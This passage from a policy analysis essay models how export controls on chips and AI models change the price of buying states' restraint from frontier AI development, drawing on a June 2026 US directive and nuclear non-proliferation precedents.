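Controls may also have helped the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that tighter controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that scarcity probably prompted many of the efficient methods in China's open models. The timing alone is weak evidence that controls caused the growth, because China set up its first national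 chip fund eight years before the 2022 controls. But if Hugging Face is right about the models, controls on China have given every other state that can download them a better fallback, and so lowered the price of those states' restraint.

Export controls have probably lowered China's odds of taking the lead and have certainly made its attempt more expensive. But its developers remain near the frontier, so China would still give up a great deal by abstaining.

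### States that were never close

The January 2025 rule would have capped each middle-tier country, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, at about 50,000 H100s for 2025 to 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). A country that used its whole allowance for one 90-day training run, at a third of peak speed, would perform about 2.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than twice California's threshold for a frontier model. But 50,000 H100s is about a thirteenth of what xAI alone had at the end of 2025. The cap would therefore lower *p* much more than *q*, because a country could still build a near-frontier model but would find it very hard to keep pace with the leaders.

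The cap would have limited imports for most middle-tier countries without reducing what donors would have to pay them for restraint. With a 2 per cent chance of success or less, a country's option to try for frontier AI is already worth nothing, so controls cannot lower its value. Donors would have saved money only on rich middle powers and coalitions, whose odds are good enough to make an attempt worthwhile.

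### The June 2026 directive

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to AI models themselves. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its two most advanced models. These were Fable 5, which was available to the public, and Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity. The requirement included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Graylin and Rosenwasser explain that it could not check its users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

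The government's reasons are still disputed. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but it understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass a model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press reports that another company alarmed officials by describing such a bypass, but that a security researcher who saw the work called it defensive research. A separate report, based on a single source, suggested that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos.

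Access came back in stages:

- On 26 June a second letter let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign employees.
- On 30 June the department lifted the licence requirement for both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.
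- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide, with tighter safeguards, after nearly three weeks.

The directive has ended, but the government could issue another under the same general export law, even though the specific control on model weights was repealed in November. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Woodward and Rogoyski add that an executive order in June created a standing process for reviewing frontier models before release.

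Emmanuel Macron, the French president, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Allies initially received no exemption, and businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task. CEPA, a think tank on European policy, says that European and Asian customers are now looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to Chinese AI. These are commentators' judgements made soon after the event, and purchasing records would be better evidence of what governments and companies did.

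### Why losing models raises the price

A control on chips lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. A control on models lowers the fallback *A*, and so raises the gain from having a domestic model. Take the state whose success chance has fallen from 0.10 to 0.05 because of chip controls. If it also loses access to foreign models worth 500 units, frontier AI is now worth 2,500 units more than its fallback, and a near-frontier system is worth 650 more:

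0.05 × 2,500 + 0.4 × 650 − 100 = 285.

The state's option is now worth more than 160 units, its value before any controls. The table shows the same calculation for states with lower odds of reaching frontier AI.

| Success chance before controls | Option before controls | After chip controls halve *p* | After the state also loses models worth 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 160 | 60 | 285 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 10 | 222.5 |
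| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 185 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 172.5 |

Most of the increase comes from near misses, because even a trailing model is valuable to a state that has lost access to the best ones. The bottom two rows therefore describe states that could plausibly build a near-frontier system. If the last state's near-miss chance were 0.05 instead of 0.4, an attempt would still lose money after the cut-off, and its option would still be worth nothing.

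A permanent loss of 500 units is an extreme case. The June directive took away two models for less than three weeks, and a state willing to run Chinese open-weight models would have lost even less. The directive mainly changed what governments expect. Each unit lost from the fallback adds 0.45 units to the value of the option in the first row, so a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of permanently losing 500 units would value its option at 82.5 after chip controls, up from 60. It would have to put that chance at about 44 per cent to cancel the whole saving from chip controls. Chip controls can therefore still lower the price of restraint if governments trust their access to models.

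Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips will not remain a chokepoint, because of more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market. It suggests adding limits on training compute and controls on who can use AI models. These measures might keep dangerous capabilities from an adversary, but they would make restraint more expensive to buy from a state that donors hope to sign up.

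### The satellite precedent

States that fear losing a foreign service sometimes build their own. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, while China built BeiDou and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the possibility of denial alone was enough to prompt these projects.

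Russia and China would probably have wanted their own systems for military reasons anyway. Galileo is stronger evidence because Europe had been allied with the United States for decades and still did not want to depend on American assurances.

AI would be harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. The three navigation systems together cost far less than the half a trillion dollars in Leicht's plan, and the technology did not improve every few months. Most states that lose confidence in American models will therefore look for another supplier before they try to build their own. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative, although Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future ones too. A state that switches recovers part of its fallback, so the price of its restraint comes back down, but Washington can no longer offer it American models as a rare benefit.

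Only a group of rich states could afford the Galileo route, and such a group might also retaliate by withholding chip-making equipment. These states' options are also worth the most, so a cut-off would most encourage an attempt by the states most likely to succeed.

### A state that is prevented and a state that has agreed

Controls reduce what donors pay partly by shifting the cost to the state. Everything in the next table is measured relative to the fallback the first state had before any controls.

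| Situation | Fallback | Option | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any controls | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| After chip controls | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| After chip controls and the loss of models | −500 | 285 | −215 |
| Signs, and gets the models back but no payment | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After chip controls alone, donors could buy the state's restraint for 60 units, but the state would still be 100 units poorer than when it began. It might reasonably ask for the full 160, because the buyers themselves had driven down the price. After also losing access to the models, it would sign for no payment if signing restored its access, because 0 is better than −215. A threat can therefore cost donors less than compensation, even though it makes the option to pursue frontier AI more valuable to the state.

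Such an agreement would last only as long as the threat worked, and the state would have little reason to comply once it had a substitute for the American models. By contrast, the American guarantee to South Korea in the 1970s gave Seoul a reason to keep its promise for as long as the guarantee held.

Export controls can prevent a state from building frontier AI, but they don't commit it to restraint. The state can still smuggle chips, rent them abroad, look for more efficient methods and refuse inspections. Its odds of reaching frontier AI can also recover when the supplier changes its policy, as Washington did several times between 2022 and 2026. A state that has agreed to restraint may still cheat, but an agreement can require it to report its data centres and accept inspections.

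Controls can increase the risk to everyone else. One state in the earlier example has a 0.10 chance of success if it tries and a 0.05 chance of trying, so its probability of reaching the frontier is 0.005. If chip controls halve its chance of success but anger over them triples its chance of trying, that probability rises to 0.0075. Nobody knows how strongly governments react in this way. The reactions to the middle tier and to the June directive suggest that some would, but no government outside the United States and China has yet started a frontier programme in response.

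Chip controls are most useful alongside an agreement, where they can limit the damage if a member cheats or leaves. Washington could keep the controls on smugglers and on states that refuse to sign, and relax them for members' approved uses.

Controls on models reduce what an agreement can offer. Suppose donors promise the first state model access worth 200 units in return for giving up its option, which is worth 160. The state should accept only if it thinks the access is at least 80 per cent likely to last, and fewer governments will think so after June 2026.

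## Are the states that are cheapest to compensate the ones whose restraint matters least?

Donors with a limited budget have to decide whose restraint to buy first, and the states that would sign for least look like the worst buy. A well-informed state will accept no less than the value of its option, *O*, which rises with its success chance *p*. The risk that its abstention removes rises with *p* too. If *T* is the chance that the state would otherwise try, and *H* is the harm that would follow if it reached the frontier, that risk is

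*T* × *p* × *H*.

Cheap signatures would therefore remove little risk, and an agreement could fill up with members that were never going to build anything dangerous.

Both premises are right, but a donor also has to ask how much risk each unit of money removes. Suppose the price were simply the success chance times the prize, *p*(*F* − *A*). Each unit spent would then remove

*TpH* / *p*(*F* − *A*) = *TH* / (*F* − *A*),

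and *p* cancels. Ten states with a 1 per cent chance would cost as much as one state with a 10 per cent chance and, if all were equally likely to try, their signatures would remove the same expected harm. Low-odds states would be no worse a purchase.

### What breaks the proportion

Actual prices are not proportional to *p*, because an attempt costs about the same whatever the chance of success. The table compares two invented states and sets the harm at 1. As in the running example, the frontier prize is 2,000 units, near misses add 60 and the attempt costs 100, so a fixed 40 units comes off each state's price.

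| Case | Success chance *p* | Price | Chance of trying *T* | Risk removed | Risk removed per 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price proportional to *p* | 0.10 | 200 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| | 0.04 | 80 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Fixed cost included | 0.10 | 160 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| | 0.04 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| Fixed cost included, state unlikely to try | 0.04 | 40 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.005 |

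The fixed 40 units take a fifth off the price of the state with better odds and half off the price of the other. This makes the low-odds state the better buy, and the bargain improves as a state's odds get closer to the break-even point. The correction can also raise a state's price. A state that has lost foreign models worth 500 units and has a 1 per cent chance of success would ask for 185 units, 25 for the frontier prize and 160 for a trailing model. Donors would then pay a lot to remove very little frontier risk.

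In the last row, the low-odds state has an option worth 40 units but almost certainly would not use it, perhaps because its voters want the money spent elsewhere. It can still ask for 40 units in compensation. Buyers of carbon credits have the same problem when they pay an owner to spare a forest that nobody planned to cut down.

The price already rises with *p* but does not depend on *T*, so value for money depends more on whether a state would try than on its odds of success. The overconfident government from the first section has a true chance of 2 per cent and asks for 160 units, but it is 90 per cent likely to try. Its signature removes 0.011 per 100 units, more than twice the figure for the reluctant state in the last row.

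The objection to cheap signatures is therefore strongest if governments with poor odds seldom try to reach frontier AI. Probably most don't, since they can see the cost in advance. But donors cannot observe *T* directly, and a government that wants to be paid has an incentive to exaggerate it.

### Thirty small chances

Low-odds states are also numerous. If 30 states each have an independent 1 per cent chance of reaching the frontier, the chance that at least one of them does is

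1 − 0.99<sup>30</sup> = 26 per cent.

That is well above the 4 to 15 per cent estimated earlier for a coalition of rich democracies, but it assumes that all 30 try. If each has only a one in ten chance of trying, the total falls to 3 per cent.

It also assumes that the states' chances of success are independent. Suppose instead that all 30 depend on the same cheap training method, which has a 1 per cent chance of appearing and would let them all succeed. The chance that any of them succeeds is then 1 per cent, but all 30 would succeed together.

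How much one state's restraint reduces risk depends on who else is still building. If the other contenders have a combined chance *P* of reaching frontier AI, a state with chance *p* that gives up its attempt lowers the chance that anybody reaches it by only *p*(1 − *P*). American developers are already at the frontier, so *P* is 1, and no other state's abstention lowers that chance at all. The chance that anybody reaches frontier AI matters most to people who fear loss of control, because one reckless project would be enough to cause it. People who worry more about misuse would count each additional state with frontier AI as a further danger, so they would value a state's restraint even while the leaders carry on.

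If the leaders stop, the restraint of low-odds states matters much more, because the frontier stops moving and a follower that would have ended just behind it can catch up. In the running example, a state with a 2 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of a near miss could then have up to a 42 per cent chance of success. Its option would be worth 0.42 × 2,000 − 100 = 740 units, up from nothing. Donors who leave such a state until last may find its restraint both expensive and important. The 42 per cent assumes that the state can still buy chips, which a coalition of leaders would try to prevent.

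A state's odds of reaching frontier AI would also change during a long agreement. MIRI expects non-members' chips to wear out and become outdated, but warns that research outside the agreement could reduce the number of chips a dangerous model needs. It thinks a state short of compute would need many years of such research to cancel the coalition's advantage. That looks optimistic, because training has been getting cheaper at rates from threefold to 60-fold a year. But the leading developers did much of the research behind those rates, and the agreement would ban them from continuing it.

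### Hosts and suppliers

Some states matter because of what they let others do. A developer could move its research from a member state to a country that has not signed, and its researchers could move too. So few people can advance frontier AI that, in MIRI's view, even a handful could give a foreign programme disproportionate capability.

Suppose a country has a 0.1 per cent chance of building frontier AI itself, but its data centres would raise a better-placed foreign developer's chance from 5 to 10 per cent. Refusing to host that developer would remove 50 times as much risk as giving up its own attempt. The price of that refusal does not depend on the country's own chance of building frontier AI. The country would want compensation for lost rent and construction work, or permission to keep the site open for approved models.

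Supplier states can affect everybody's odds at once. They include Taiwan (TSMC), the Netherlands (ASML), and the two countries whose companies dominate the market for high-bandwidth memory, South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) and the United States (Micron). According to Belfield, each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. If one supplier state joined and halved the odds of all 30 low-odds states, the chance that at least one of them reaches frontier AI would fall from 26 to 14 per cent. If one of the 30 joined instead, that chance would fall by less than a percentage point.

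An agreement therefore needs the Netherlands and Taiwan, whatever their own odds of reaching frontier AI. Taiwan's status makes it hard for it to sign treaties, but Scher and colleagues point to a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and accepts inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

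The United States already seeks out partners for their place in the AI supply chain. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains with nine partners, including South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The Netherlands and Taiwan did not sign. The declaration is about theft, smuggling and coercion, so it does not commit its signatories to hold back from building AI.

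More states could also gain supply-chain leverage. Forethought advises middle powers against building frontier AI and suggests that they invest in industries that powerful AI will need, such as semiconductors, batteries and robots. A state that took this advice would still be unlikely to reach frontier AI, but other countries would have more reason to want it to sign an agreement, and it could ask for more compensation in return.

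### Members that add weight

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best evidence that members with no prospect of building a weapon can matter. It has 191 parties, and since only about 31 countries ever explored building a bomb, at least 160 of them gave up a weapon they had never pursued. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the funder Longview Philanthropy, credits security guarantees, controls and sanctions with limiting the spread of the bomb. He thinks the norm created by nearly universal membership may have mattered even more.

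Members also wrote international export guidelines into their own laws, which left smugglers fewer places to work from. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually joined a regional ban that opened in 1967, which reassured neighbours who might otherwise have started their own programmes.

The norm's effect is hard to separate from that of the guarantees and sanctions. India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs, and North Korea left it. The taboo on nuclear weapons also grew out of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and AI has had no comparable disaster.

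States that are unlikely to reach frontier AI may be less willing to lend legitimacy to rules that others wrote. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Schwab and colleagues note that five were Latin American, the rest were rich, and none came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

Each new member also makes monitoring easier, because it leaves fewer states to watch and more to share the work. Members have to watch every state that stays outside, even a harmless one, and MIRI points out that this burden falls most heavily on small members with little intelligence capacity.

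### What existing proposals offer

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, and many proposals for governing AI borrow from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The proposals differ mainly in who leads, and therefore in what the leaders can offer a state that is unlikely to reach frontier AI.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a coalition led by the United States and China. The two would be the first members of its executive council, each with a veto, and states with particular leverage over AI might join the council later. Ordinary members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and poorer countries would get technical help and cost-sharing. The council's members would fund the regular budget. States that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and could face import bans on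 their AI services.

The main burden on a member state unlikely to reach frontier AI would be inspection. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The $4.2 million computing centre in Cape Town would probably exceed that limit. A price based on *O* alone would be zero for most such states and would leave out the burden of inspection.

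This kind of agreement also needs the United States and China, which are not close to reaching one. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He and President Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but left this out of their written statements.

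A second group of proposals would start without the superpowers as members. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement that takes effect once its members represent at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population. It relies on export and import restrictions, followed by sanctions that all members escalate together, and offers no payments. A member unlikely to reach frontier AI would gain some protection against catastrophe or domination by a superpower, and would avoid the trade losses that outsiders face.

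The population threshold gives some of these states bargaining power. The EU, Canada, Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea produce about three-tenths of the world's output but have only about 9 per cent of its people. To meet the threshold, they would need members with roughly 900 million more people, which means India or several countries the size of Nigeria, Pakistan and Indonesia. A state with almost no chance of building frontier AI could therefore decide whether the agreement takes effect, and could demand payment for joining.

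Norway and Finland led 20 countries and the EU in calling for measures to control frontier models, but Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as just a call to action. An essay summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) suggests that middle powers use a milder measure than sanctions and make access to their combined markets conditional on safety tests and independent audits. Under this plan too, a populous state that is unlikely to reach frontier AI would contribute its customers.

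Belfield follows the nuclear model more closely. An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and only certified states could import the most advanced chips. The agency would also promote research and share benefits. A state would have to regulate its developers, which is a small burden if it has none. The reward is small too, since the right to import chips is worth little to a country that can afford only a few hundred.

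Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, object that the comparison with nuclear non-proliferation raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also considers the comparison inadequate, and likens its own proposal to a defensive alliance of former rivals against an urgent common threat. Allies usually contribute to a common defence without being paid. Such an alliance works only if governments believe in the threat, and those that do would need little compensation under any of these proposals.

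### Equal benefits or a price for each state

Donors could offer every state the same benefits or pay each one its own price. Suppose 50 states are eligible. Ten have a 10 per cent chance of reaching the frontier and would sign for 160 units, ten have a 4 per cent chance and would sign for 40, and 30 have a 1 per cent chance and would sign for nothing. If none signed and all tried, there would be an 83 per cent chance that at least one reached the frontier.

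| Offer | Total cost | Who signs | Chance that a state outside succeeds, if all outside try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state's own price | 2,000 | All 50 | 0% |
| 40 units to every state | 1,600 | The 40 with the lowest odds | 65% |
| 160 units to every state | 8,000 | All 50 | 0% |

Offering every state 40 units costs a fifth less than paying each state its own price, because the ten states that matter most decline the offer. An equal payment large enough to bring them in costs four times as much as individual prices. The extra cost is smaller for benefits that donors can extend to another country at little cost, such as access to a model they have already trained. Chips and security guarantees are scarce, so donors have more reason to reserve them for particular states.

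Paying each state its own price creates other problems. In the running example, each extra percentage point of *p* adds 20 units to a state's price. A government that could raise its *p* by one point for 10 units would profit by starting a programme just before the talks, and the donors would have paid it to move closer to the frontier. The money would also go to governments that had not chosen restraint instead of those that already had.

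A government could also infer from the size of the offer how likely the donors think it is to reach frontier AI. A minister who has promised the country a place among the AI powers cannot easily announce that foreigners think it has no chance. The government might reject the donors' estimate as self-serving, or start a programme to disprove it. Even if it privately accepted the estimate, it could be too embarrassed to sign.

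The nuclear record suggests a way around this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty imposed the same obligations on every state without the bomb and promised them all help with peaceful nuclear technology. The superpowers also made separate bargains with particular allies, mostly over military protection. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later received economic and security assistance for giving up the Soviet weapons on their soil, as Asterisk recounts. Because the assistance was for giving up existing weapons, nobody had to tell Ukraine how likely it was to build its own bomb.

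An AI agreement could likewise give every member the same basic benefits and pay extra for what a state gives up, such as chips placed under monitoring, cancelled orders or a closed training programme. MIRI's suggestion to fund posts in safer research for former AI developers works this way, because the money would go only to countries that have such people. A state with nothing to give up would receive only the basic benefits, and nobody would have to judge how likely it was to reach frontier AI.

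Payments of this kind could still encourage governments to stockpile chips before signing. Donors could count only the chips a state owned on a date before the talks began, but that helps only if governments did not expect the talks.
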